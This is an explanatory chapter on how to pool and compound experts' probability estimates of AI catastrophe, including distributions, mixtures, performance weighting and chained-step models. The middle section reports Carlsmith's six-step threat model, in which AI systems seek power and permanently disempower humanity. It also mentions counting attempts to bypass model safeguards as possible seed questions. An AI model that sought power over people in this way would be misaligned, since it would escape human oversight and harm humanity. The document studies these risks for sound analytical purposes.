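The pooling rules so far treat each expert's answer as a single number. Many experts would rather give a range, such as 0.01% to 10% for the hazard of the next training run. Accounting for these ranges can more than double a pooled probability, even if every expert's best guess stays the same.

To use a range, an analyst has to turn it into a distribution over the hazard, which describes how plausible each possible value is. Models that multiply several uncertain steps also produce such distributions.

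### From a range to a distribution

Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the hazard lies between 0.01% and 10%. Analysts usually take this to mean a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. That makes 0.01% the 5th percentile, the value with 5% of the probability below it, and 10% the 95th. Percentiles are also called quantiles. The range fixes only these two points, so the analyst has to choose the shape of the rest of the distribution.

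The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, is a common choice for quantities that span several orders of magnitude. The base-ten logarithms of 0.01% and 10% are −4 and −1. The curve is centred halfway between them, at −2.5, so the median hazard is 0.32%. The middle 90% of the curve, from −4 to −1, is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 3/3.29, or 0.91 orders of magnitude (2.10 in natural logarithms).

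The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. Here the multiplier is about 9.1, so the mean is 2.9%. If the expert's range had covered two orders of magnitude around the same median, the multiplier would have been only 2.7.

However, a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. This one assigns a 0.3% probability to hazards above 100%, which are impossible, and those values account for about a quarter of the mean.

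A bell curve in log odds avoids this problem, because every value of the log odds corresponds to a probability between 0% and 100%. Fitted to the same range, it has a median of 0.33% and a mean of 2.1%. Other shapes fit the range equally well:

| Shape fitted to a 90% range of 0.01% to 10% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.32% | 2.9% |
| Lognormal, cut off at 100% and rescaled | 0.31% | 2.1% |
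| Bell curve in log odds | 0.33% | 2.1% |
| Beta distribution (a standard family for quantities between 0% and 100%) | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Flat between 0% and 0.01%, between 0.01% and 10%, and between 10% and 100% | 5.0% | 7.3% |

The last row uses a method that *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) lists as a popular alternative to fitting a standard curve. The analyst picks the distribution that matches the expert's percentiles while adding as little information as possible relative to a background distribution. The mean is 7.3% if the background treats all percentage points alike, but 3.3% if it treats all orders of magnitude alike.

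The analyst can rule out some of these shapes by asking the expert for a median. It would also help to ask about the top of the range, because in the log-odds version more than half of the mean comes from the 5% chance that the hazard is above 10%. That version gives a 0.4% chance that the hazard is above 50%, while the flat version gives 2.8%, so asking the expert for this probability would help the analyst choose between them.

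### Three ways to pool two distributions

If the panel members who said 0.01% and 10% are each 90% sure that the true odds are within a factor of ten of their answer, their ranges are 0.001% to 0.1% and 1.1% to 53%, which don't overlap. An analyst can represent each member's view as a bell curve in log odds and pool the two curves in three ways.

Mixing extends the linear pool to whole distributions. The analyst averages the experts' densities (the heights of their curves) at every possible value of the hazard. The result has two humps, one around 0.01% and one around 10%.

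Quantile averaging takes the mean of the experts' values at each quantile, such as the 5th percentile, the median, and the 95th percentile. The resulting distribution has a single peak around 5%.

The logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the two densities at each value and rescales the results, also has a single peak, but at around 0.33%, in the gap between the experts' ranges (0.1% to 1.1%). Each expert gave only about a 5% chance that the hazard was in that gap, while the pool gives it a 61% chance.

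| Distribution | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that the hazard is in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low expert | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 5% |
| High expert | 1.1% | 10% | 53% | 16% | 5% |
| Mixture | 0.002% | 0.33% | 40% | 8.1% | 5% |
| Quantile average | 0.55% | 5.0% | 26% | 8.1% | 12% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.03% | 0.33% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 61% |

The logarithmic pool favours values between the two experts' estimates because it gives low density to any value that one expert considers nearly impossible. On the log-odds scale, both experts' densities at a probability of 0.33% are about 4% of their peaks, so their geometric mean is also about 4%. At 0.01%, the low expert's density is at its peak, but the high expert's is about four millionths of its peak, so the geometric mean is about 0.2%.

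As with single numbers, the mixture suits experts with rival theories, and the logarithmic pool suits experts who have misjudged the same evidence. But if both misjudged it, both were overconfident, since each claimed to be within a factor of ten and their answers are a factor of a thousand apart. The pooled distribution should then be wider than either expert's. However, the logarithmic pool is only as wide as each of theirs on the log-odds scale, and would be even if they disagreed by a factor of a million.

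Quantile averaging has a similar weakness. Cooke proves that the variance of a mixture equals the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so a mixture widens as the experts' means move apart. The variance of a quantile average can't exceed the average of the experts' variances, however far apart their means are. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and outside both.

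Quantile averaging also gives different results on different scales. In the table, each averaged percentile is close to half the high expert's, because the low expert's percentiles are almost zero. Averaging the percentiles of the log odds instead would give a distribution centred on 0.33%, which would match the logarithmic pool exactly because the experts' curves are equally wide. Mixtures and logarithmic pools are the same on either scale.

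Cooke does consider quantile averaging appropriate for interpolation. For example, an expert may give distributions for how far a pollutant will spread sideways at 10 and 20 kilometres from its source. The expert's distribution for 15 kilometres is probably between the two, but a mixture of them could be wider than the distribution for 20 kilometres. An analyst with one expert's distributions for AI risk by 2030 and by 2050 could likewise average their quantiles to estimate the distribution for 2040.

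If all five panel members have the same factor-of-ten uncertainty, the mean of the mixture is 13.7%, compared with 12.2% for the linear pool of their single answers. The mean of the logarithmic pool is 2.4%, compared with 1.0% for the log-odds pool of their single answers. The gap between linear and logarithmic pooling shrinks from about twelvefold to about sixfold.

*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' probabilities that the quantity is at or below a given value, and repeating this for every possible value. On this panel, the result is the distribution of the member who said 1%, and its mean is also 2.4%.

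All these figures assume the panel's original answers were medians. If the members had already averaged over their own uncertainty, their answers were means, and the linear pool should stay at 12.2%.

### Weighting experts by their performance

Mixtures with equal weights can be very wide. Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, is meant to narrow them by giving more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, ice sheets and the long eruption on Montserrat.

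The experts first answer seed questions, which are questions from their field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for instance, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The analyst then calculates two scores.

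Statistical accuracy, or calibration, measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's percentiles imply. Over many questions, about 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. On ten questions, an expert scores about 0.10 if four true answers fall outside the 5th-to-95th percentile ranges, two on each side, and about 0.002 if six do, three on each side. Both scores assume that the other answers split evenly around the medians.

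Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a background distribution. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% ranges. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores. Someone who gives extremely wide ranges can be accurate but will get little weight, as will someone whose narrow ranges usually miss.

Cooke compared three ways of pooling in 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions:

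| Pool | Average statistical accuracy | Average informativeness | Studies in which accuracy was below 0.05 | Studies in which the pool had the best combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture weighted by performance | 0.54 | 1.01 | 3 | 40 |
| Mixture with equal weights | 0.31 | 0.49 | 2 | 5 |
| Quantile average | 0.16 | 1.03 | 28 | 4 |

The quantile averages were about as informative as the performance-weighted mixtures but much less accurate. In 15 studies, their accuracy score was below 0.001.

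Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about quantile averaging. They showed that it gives the same mean as mixing, as in the table of two experts above, but a lower variance. They also found that quantile averages did better than mixtures on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whether the mixtures were overconfident or underconfident.

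The two results may differ because economists forecasting next year's growth mostly give overlapping ranges, while experts in Cooke's studies often don't. The AI panel is more like the experts in Cooke's studies because its answers are so far apart.

Cooke's comparison is biased towards performance weighting because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Cooke and colleagues therefore set the weights on 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. They scored better because they produced more informative distributions, not more accurate ones. Their average accuracy on the test questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

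Critics have suggested that an expert's score on a few seed questions may be mostly luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95% of the reshuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Cooke's team estimates that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

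The weights can still be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of them received all of it in some sets and none in others. If the same happened on the AI panel, the choice of seed questions could put the pooled answer anywhere from 0.01% to 50%.

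An analyst working on AI would also have trouble finding seed questions. Cooke and colleagues admit that writing good ones requires deep knowledge of the subject, even in established fields. The analyst could ask how many attempts to bypass a new model's safeguards will succeed, or how many serious incidents developers will report next year. The answers would show which experts habitually give ranges that are too narrow. But unlike these counts, the hazard of a training run will never be observed directly.

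Asking experts for distributions helps even without seed questions. In the salmonella example, the true number was 200. The average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of the equally weighted mixture of their distributions was close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times that from taking the median of the mixture.

### The mean or a percentile: the earthquake dispute

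Pooling gives the analyst a distribution, but a regulator with a limit of 0.5% still needs a single number to compare with that limit. Earthquake engineers have argued for decades about which number to use.

Designers of nuclear power plants need to know how often shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Since large earthquakes are rare, analysts use a logic tree, whose branches represent alternative models of where earthquakes occur and how the ground responds. Each branch has a weight, and each path through the tree gives its own estimate of the hazard.

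In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each assessed the seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their median estimates for a given site were broadly similar, but Livermore's range was wider, which made its mean much higher. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) reports that this discrepancy led to formal guidelines on how to capture experts' uncertainty. There is still no single agreed number to design for, and designers may use either the mean or the 84th percentile.

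McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, argue that if a decision requires a single number, the mean is always preferable to a percentile. They point out that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability, established safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Musson (2005) also defends the mean, and its supporters contend that percentiles discard the probabilities. Abrahamson and Bommer (2005) instead describe the hazard with percentiles.

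*Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva) explains the disagreement with an example about biased coins. Tim has two coins, with a 40% and a 30% chance of heads. Tom has three, with chances of 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks Tim or Tom at random, and then one of that person's coins at random, the chance of heads is 54%. If they pick again before every toss, 54% of tosses will be heads in the long run. If they pick once and keep tossing the same coin, the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, depending on the coin.

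Marzocchi and colleagues compare an earthquake site to a single coin tossed repeatedly, because the true hazard doesn't change every year to match a different branch. They therefore recommend describing the whole distribution. If someone insists on one number, they consider the mean no more legitimate than the median. They warn that testing only the mean against observations can lead scientists to reject reliable models.

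They also object to treating the weights as the probability that each branch is true, since practitioners don't believe any branch is exactly right. *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards* reports Marzocchi and Jordan's reply that a weight can be the probability that a model is the best one available. The same reply would help an analyst who averages the AI panel without believing any member's number is exactly right.

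Another complaint is that a few extreme branches can determine the mean. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, based on the 2023 US hazard model, shows the mean's percentile in each area and warns that outliers probably dominate where that percentile is far from the 50th. For the log-odds distribution fitted to a range of 0.01% to 10%, the mean of 2.1% lies at about the 81st percentile.

That distribution shows how much the choice could matter for AI:

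| Number reported | Value | Project halted at a limit of 0.5%? | Project halted at a limit of 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.33% | No | No |
| Mean | 2.1% | Yes | No |
| 84th percentile | 2.7% | Yes | No |
| 95th percentile | 10% | Yes | Yes |

Earthquake engineers usually face less uncertainty than this. In two detailed studies of a Swiss nuclear site, the middle 90% of estimates for the shaking expected at a given frequency spanned a factor of roughly three to six, compared with 1,000 for the AI expert's hazard.

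*Epistemic and Non-epistemic Values in Earthquake Engineering* treats the choice between the mean and a percentile as depending partly on what the estimate is for. A high percentile builds in caution, but in an odd way, because it ignores how high the values above it are. If the worst 5% of the AI expert's distribution moved from just above 10% to near 100%, the mean would more than double, while the 84th percentile would stay the same. A regulator could apply caution more consistently by using the mean and setting a stricter limit.

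### One event or many

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, the decision analyst Howard (1988) had already worked out when the mean is enough. Howard imagines a "definitive number" that a person would adopt as the probability if they knew it. For one of the coins above, it is the coin's true chance of heads. A person who doesn't know the number has a distribution over it.

The probability of a single event must be the mean of that distribution. If the definitive number is h₁ with probability q₁, h₂ with probability q₂, and so on, the event's probability is q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + …, which is the mean. Someone who used the median instead would contradict their own beliefs. Someone betting on one toss of Tim's or Tom's unknown coin should therefore use 54%, even though no coin has that probability.

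The same holds for any decision that the person must make without further information. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) likewise argues that describing uncertainty about a probability often has no value to a decision-maker. A regulator who must approve or reject one training run before learning anything more would make the same decision whether the hazard is known to be 2.1% or is described by a distribution with a mean of 2.1%.

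The distribution becomes useful if the regulator can investigate before deciding. With a limit of 5%, the regulator would approve a run with a mean hazard of 2.1%, but there is about a 10% chance that the true hazard is above the limit and that a perfect investigation would therefore change the decision. Howard adds that learning the definitive number can never be worth more than learning whether the event itself will happen.

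For repeated events, the mean is not enough. If the same unknown coin is tossed twice, the chance of two heads is the mean of the squared probabilities, which is 33%, rather than the square of the mean, which is 29%. In general, the probability of any given number of occurrences in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution, which are the means of h, h², …, hⁿ.

This is because each occurrence is also evidence about the definitive number. After one head, Tom's coins become more likely, so the chance of a second head rises to 61%. Howard shows that, for the same reason, one failure in a group of nuclear reactors can greatly raise the probability of another, even if the initial probability is low. If an engineer used the log-odds distribution with a mean of 2.1% for the chance that each reactor in a group fails, one failure would raise the probability for the next reactor to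 about 20%.

The shape of a pooled distribution can therefore matter even when its mean doesn't change. The mixture and the quantile average of the two AI experts' distributions both have means of 8.1%, so they imply the same probability for one event. If the same distributions described a group of reactors, one failure would raise the probability of the next to 33% under the mixture, but only to 17% under the quantile average. There may be no second event after an AI catastrophe, but the chance of surviving a series of training runs with the same unknown hazard also depends on the whole distribution.

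## Multiplying uncertain steps toward catastrophe

Some experts reach a probability of catastrophe by dividing the path to it into steps. If A, B and C must all happen, then

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability that they all happen, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Combining estimates from several people is harder, because the analyst must decide whether to pool their probabilities for each step before multiplying, or to multiply each person's probabilities first and pool the results.

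### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems seeking power over people will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters.

| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
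|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes plans, and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
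| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every step, and warns that the figure is unstable. It ranges from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones. By May 2022, Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain would get 9.9% by multiplying the other four.

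The superforecasters' median estimate for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. The medians for different steps can come from different people, so the product of those medians needn't match any one forecaster's estimate.

Carlsmith lists three ways a chain of steps can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also avoid very high probabilities, in which case adding steps lowers the product. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't get a product above 53% with six steps, or 35% with ten. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps doesn't. But using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

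Reviewers of the report disagreed by a factor of more than three million. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number much too low and put the risk above 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1% for the third step and 0.5% for the fifth, which lowered the product to 0.00002%. The premises are still in dispute. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that nobody has established a strong enough version of the thesis that agents with very different goals would all seek power as a means to those goals.

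### Mixing different people's answers

In 2022 a health economist argued that analysts who multiply best guesses overlook how often one step in the chain is very unlikely. The argument was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that offered prizes for changing its views on AI risk. The contest assumed that someone would build artificial general intelligence, so the economist dropped Carlsmith's first step. It also covered only AI that is out of control, so the economist added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AI to cause extinction.

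The economist surveyed 42 people from three websites where AI risk is a common topic. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts, at least marginally. Each gave a single probability for each step. The economist changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, then ran the following simulation:

1. Pick one person's answer to the first step at random.
2. Pick an answer to each of the other five steps in the same way, usually from a different person each time.
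3. Multiply the six answers.
4. Repeat 5,000 times.

About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%. The economist averaged their log odds to get the headline figure of 1.6%.

The economist said many of the products were low because high answers can't make up for low ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% wouldn't raise that.

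This explains why the distribution is lopsided, but it doesn't lower the mean. When the draws for different steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from chance variation in the simulation. Multiplying the respondents' average answers to the six steps gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%, so the fall to 1.6% came from the choice of average.

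### The method's origin in the Fermi paradox

The economist borrowed the simulation from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the vast number of places where extraterrestrial civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. Astronomers often use the Drake equation to estimate N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. The equation multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life.

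In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) collected published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation, whose product is N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. They drew one estimate at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting values of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below 1. Someone who takes the published estimates seriously should therefore think there is roughly a one in three chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

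A simpler example in the paper shows how much the distribution matters. Suppose the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Drawing the factors at random instead leaves the expected number at 100 but produces an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

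The expected number stays the same while the probability of an empty galaxy changes enormously, because the two are not proportional. For a given N, the probability of an empty galaxy is about e^(−N). This is 99% if N is 0.01 and practically zero if N is 100, and raising N to a million hardly changes it. The correct calculation averages e^(−N) over the possible values of N. Sandberg and colleagues give this formula in a footnote and use the share of simulations with N below 1 as a close approximation.

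So their answer is an arithmetic mean of probabilities. Each product in the AI simulation is already the probability of the event, so the distribution reduces to its mean, 9.65%, as with Howard's definitive number.

### Whether the distribution was the point

One commenter on the economist's essay noticed that the simulation's results are inconsistent with its headline probability of 1.6%. In 7.6% of the simulated chains, the risk was above 35%. If there is a 7.6% chance of living in such a world, the overall probability must be at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, even if the risk everywhere else is zero.

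The economist replied that both averages were defensible, but weakly preferred averaging log odds and thought the distribution mattered more than any summary of it. Suppose a homeowner hears that houses in the neighbourhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then says that the risk is 50% if an incompetent electrician called Smith did the wiring and about 1% otherwise. The homeowner should find out whether Smith did the wiring, because the two cases call for different precautions. Similarly, funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

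That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't support 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe.

The simulated distribution also probably doesn't describe possible worlds the way the wiring example does. Another commenter imagined two respondents who both answer 50%. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, which nobody can investigate in advance. The other thinks that making AI safe is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and that research could show which. The survey asked only for single numbers, so the simulation treats these two people identically. Its spread reflects disagreement between respondents, and the world needn't match any of the chains the simulation assembled from their answers.

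### Multiplying before pooling

Drawing the probability of each step from a different person also discards the correlation between one person's answers. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and expert A gives 90% for each while expert B gives 1% for each.

| | First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Expert B | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average | 45.5% | 45.5% | 40.5% |

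Averaging the two experts' products gives 40.5%, but averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 45.5% × 45.5%, or 20.7%. Random mixing also gives 20.7% on average, because half of its chains combine one expert's first step with the other's second. Each of those chains gives a 0.9% probability of catastrophe, which matches neither expert's estimate.

If x and y are an expert's answers to the two steps, then

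mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much people who give high answers for one step also tend to give high answers for the other. Here it is 19.8 percentage points, the whole difference between 40.5% and 20.7%.

If one of the two experts is right and each is equally likely to be, the correct figure is 40.5%, for the same reason as with the two independent dangers earlier. If the first step happens, expert A's chance of being right rises from 50% to 98.9%, which raises the probability of the second step from 45.5% to 89%.

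An analyst should multiply each person's step probabilities together first, then pool the products across people. Each product is one person's probability of catastrophe, which is what the pooling rules are meant to combine, whereas an answer to a later step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

The error grows with the number of steps. If A and B each repeated their answers over six steps, averaging their products would give 26.6%, while averaging each step first would give 0.9%. Suppose each member of the panel of five had reached their answer through six equally probable steps. The linear pool of their products would still be 12.2%, but pooling each step first would give 1.8%. A regulator with a 5% limit would halt the project at 12.2% and approve it at 1.8%.

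After a commenter raised the issue, the economist recalculated the survey results by multiplying each respondent's own answers. Together with the earlier figures, this shows the effect of the order of calculation:

| Order of calculation | Arithmetic mean | Mean of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix people's answers at random, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
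| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable, but mixing different people's answers instead of keeping each person's together lowers the arithmetic mean from 17.3% by a factor of 1.8. Switching to log odds lowers the figure by a further factor of six, to the headline 1.6%.

With log odds, averaging each step before multiplying makes the result far too high instead of too low. One very low answer has a limited effect on the average for its own step, but it makes that person's whole product very low, which greatly lowers the log-odds average of the products.

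The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers show the same effect. Nine reviewers gave a probability for all six steps. With Carlsmith's own estimates included, the mean of the ten products is 10.6%, while averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 5.6%. Pooling the ten products by log-odds gives 1.5%. Removing Thorstad's estimate would raise the log-odds pool to 5.2%, but the mean only to 11.8%.

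The economist accepted that correlated answers were the main weakness of the analysis, but replied that the correlations in the survey were modest and that an error of around 50% is tolerable when the uncertainty spans an order of magnitude. The economist also merged some closely related steps and still found many low-risk chains.

But mixing different respondents' answers helped to produce those chains. Ten of the 42 respondents, about a quarter, gave at least one answer below 10%. They gave 19 such answers in total, and mixing spread these across more chains, so that well over a third of the mixed chains contained one. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

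### When to pool each step first

With the linear pool, pooling each step before multiplying doesn't change the result if answers to different steps are uncorrelated. An analyst who has every expert's answer to every step can check by calculating the result both ways. The correlation can also be negative. If expert A had said 90% and 1%, and expert B 1% and 90%, each expert's product would be 0.9%, but averaging each step first would give 20.7%.

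Pooling by step can be better when people agree about the world and their answers differ only through carelessness. A person who writes 1% instead of 10% for one step makes their whole product ten times too low. Combining everyone's answers to that step, or taking their median, reduces the effect of the error. Pooling by step is hard to justify when some people give low answers to nearly every step and others give high ones, because independent slips wouldn't produce that pattern.

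Sometimes nobody can judge the whole chain, so the analyst has to ask different experts about different steps. A computer security specialist may know how well companies contain their models but have little idea when a new capability will arrive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a shortage of experts who know both AI development and the fields in which AI could do harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) nonetheless keeps the same group of experts for every quantity in a model, because estimating one quantity often helps them estimate the others.

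If different specialists estimate different steps, each should assume that the earlier steps have happened. The analyst should also look for conditions that affect several steps at once. Rapid progress, for example, might make AI harder to control and also leave governments less time to respond. Suppose two steps each have a probability of 80% if progress is rapid and 20% if it is slow, and the two speeds are equally likely. Averaging each step over the two speeds gives 50% per step, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. Multiplying the steps within each scenario first gives 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Asking each specialist for one probability per scenario accounts for this dependence between steps, even if no specialist estimates more than one step.

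## Compounding a hazard over successive training runs

A single catastrophe in a series of training runs is enough, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities of surviving each run. In a chain like Carlsmith's, the analyst instead multiplies the probabilities of the steps, because catastrophe requires all of them to happen.

### From one run to a series

If the hazards of n runs are h₁ to hₙ, the cumulative probability of catastrophe is

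P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − hₖ)

where ∏ stands for the product over all the runs. Three runs with hazards of 1%, 5% and 20% give 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 24.8%, in whatever order they come. The formula is exact even if the runs aren't independent, as long as each hazard assumes that all the earlier runs were safe.

Some dangers act all the time, so it is easier to describe them with a hazard rate λ per month. Over a very short time dt, the chance of catastrophe is about λ dt, and the chance of survival is about 1 − λ dt, which is almost the same as e^(−λ dt). Multiplying these survival chances adds up their exponents. If H is the total of λ over the whole period (its integral), the chance of survival is e^(−H), so

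P = 1 − e^(−H)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%.

Unlike a probability, H can exceed 1. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to an H of 1.39, and a rate of 1.2 a month means a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. A single run with hazard h adds −ln(1 − h) to H, which is about 0.01 for a hazard of 1% and 0.69 for a hazard of 50%. An analyst can therefore add the contributions of runs and months to H and convert the total to a probability at the end.

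### Four answers from one panel

A scale-up is the training of a model substantially more capable than any before it. Suppose the panel's five answers are hazards per scale-up and ten scale-ups lie ahead. Each member's own cumulative probability is then:

| Hazard per scale-up | Cumulative probability over ten |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

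An analyst can pool the hazards and compound the result, or compound each member's hazard and pool the results. With two pooling rules, that makes four answers:

| Calculation | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|
| Average the hazards (12.2%), then compound | 73% |
| Compound each hazard, then average | 35% |
| Compound each hazard, then take the log-odds pool | 22% |
| Take the log-odds pool of the hazards (1.0%), then compound | 10% |

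The 73% is correct if the hazard is drawn independently for each scale-up, with each of the five experts' figures equally likely to apply. The actual hazard could vary this way if some developers are much more careful than others and chance decides who performs each scale-up.

The 35% is correct if a single unknown hazard applies to all ten scale-ups and each member is equally likely to have the right figure. If the members hold rival theories of AI, whoever is right about the first scale-up is also right about the tenth, so the analyst should average the theories' cumulative probabilities. The members who said 10% and 50% contribute 33 of the 35 percentage points.

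Both calculations start from the same 12.2% hazard for a single scale-up. They differ because the mean hazard alone doesn't determine the risk over a series of scale-ups, as Howard showed for repeated events in general.

The truth may lie between the two. A theory that is right about one way of building AI may be wrong about the next, so the hazard could persist for several scale-ups and then change. If each change is a new draw from the panel's five figures, the cumulative probability depends on how often it happens:

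| How long each hazard lasts | Cumulative probability over ten scale-ups |
|---|---|
| All ten scale-ups | 35% |
| Five scale-ups | 49% |
| Two scale-ups | 66% |
| One scale-up | 73% |

### Why fresh draws give the higher figure

Fresh draws give a higher cumulative probability than persistent uncertainty for any panel whose members disagree. The chance of surviving n runs with hazard h is (1 − h)ⁿ. For two or more runs, the graph of this against h is convex, meaning that it curves upward and never falls below any of its tangents. If m is the mean hazard, the tangent at m gives

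(1 − h)ⁿ ≥ (1 − m)ⁿ − n(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹(h − m)

for every possible h. Now average both sides over the possible hazards. The average of h − m is zero, so the last term disappears:

average of (1 − h)ⁿ ≥ (1 − m)ⁿ

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The left side is the chance of survival if the same unknown hazard applies to every run (64.9% for the panel), and the right side is the chance if each run draws a new one (27.2%).

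With the log-odds pool, the order has the opposite effect, and compounding first gives the higher answer. Ten scale-ups raise the lowest member's base-10 log odds by one unit, as the probability goes from 0.01% to 0.1%. But they raise the log odds of the member who said 50% by three units, as the odds go from 1 to 1 to 1,023 to 1. Pooling first gives a hazard of about 1%, and compounding it raises the log odds by only about one unit.

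The median gives 9.6% in either order, because compounding doesn't change which member is in the middle.

The four answers also behave very differently as the series gets longer:

| Scale-ups | Average, then compound | Compound, then average | Compound, then log-odds pool | Log-odds pool, then compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 73% | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| 30 | 98% | 45% | 94% | 26% |
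| 100 | Over 99.99% | 55% | Over 99.99% | 64% |

After 100 scale-ups, the log-odds pool of the cumulative probabilities is almost 100%, even though one member still puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%. The member who said 50% per run now gives survival a chance of only one in 2¹⁰⁰, which is extreme enough to outweigh the other four estimates. A careless estimate of a single run's hazard can therefore nearly determine the pooled result over a long series.

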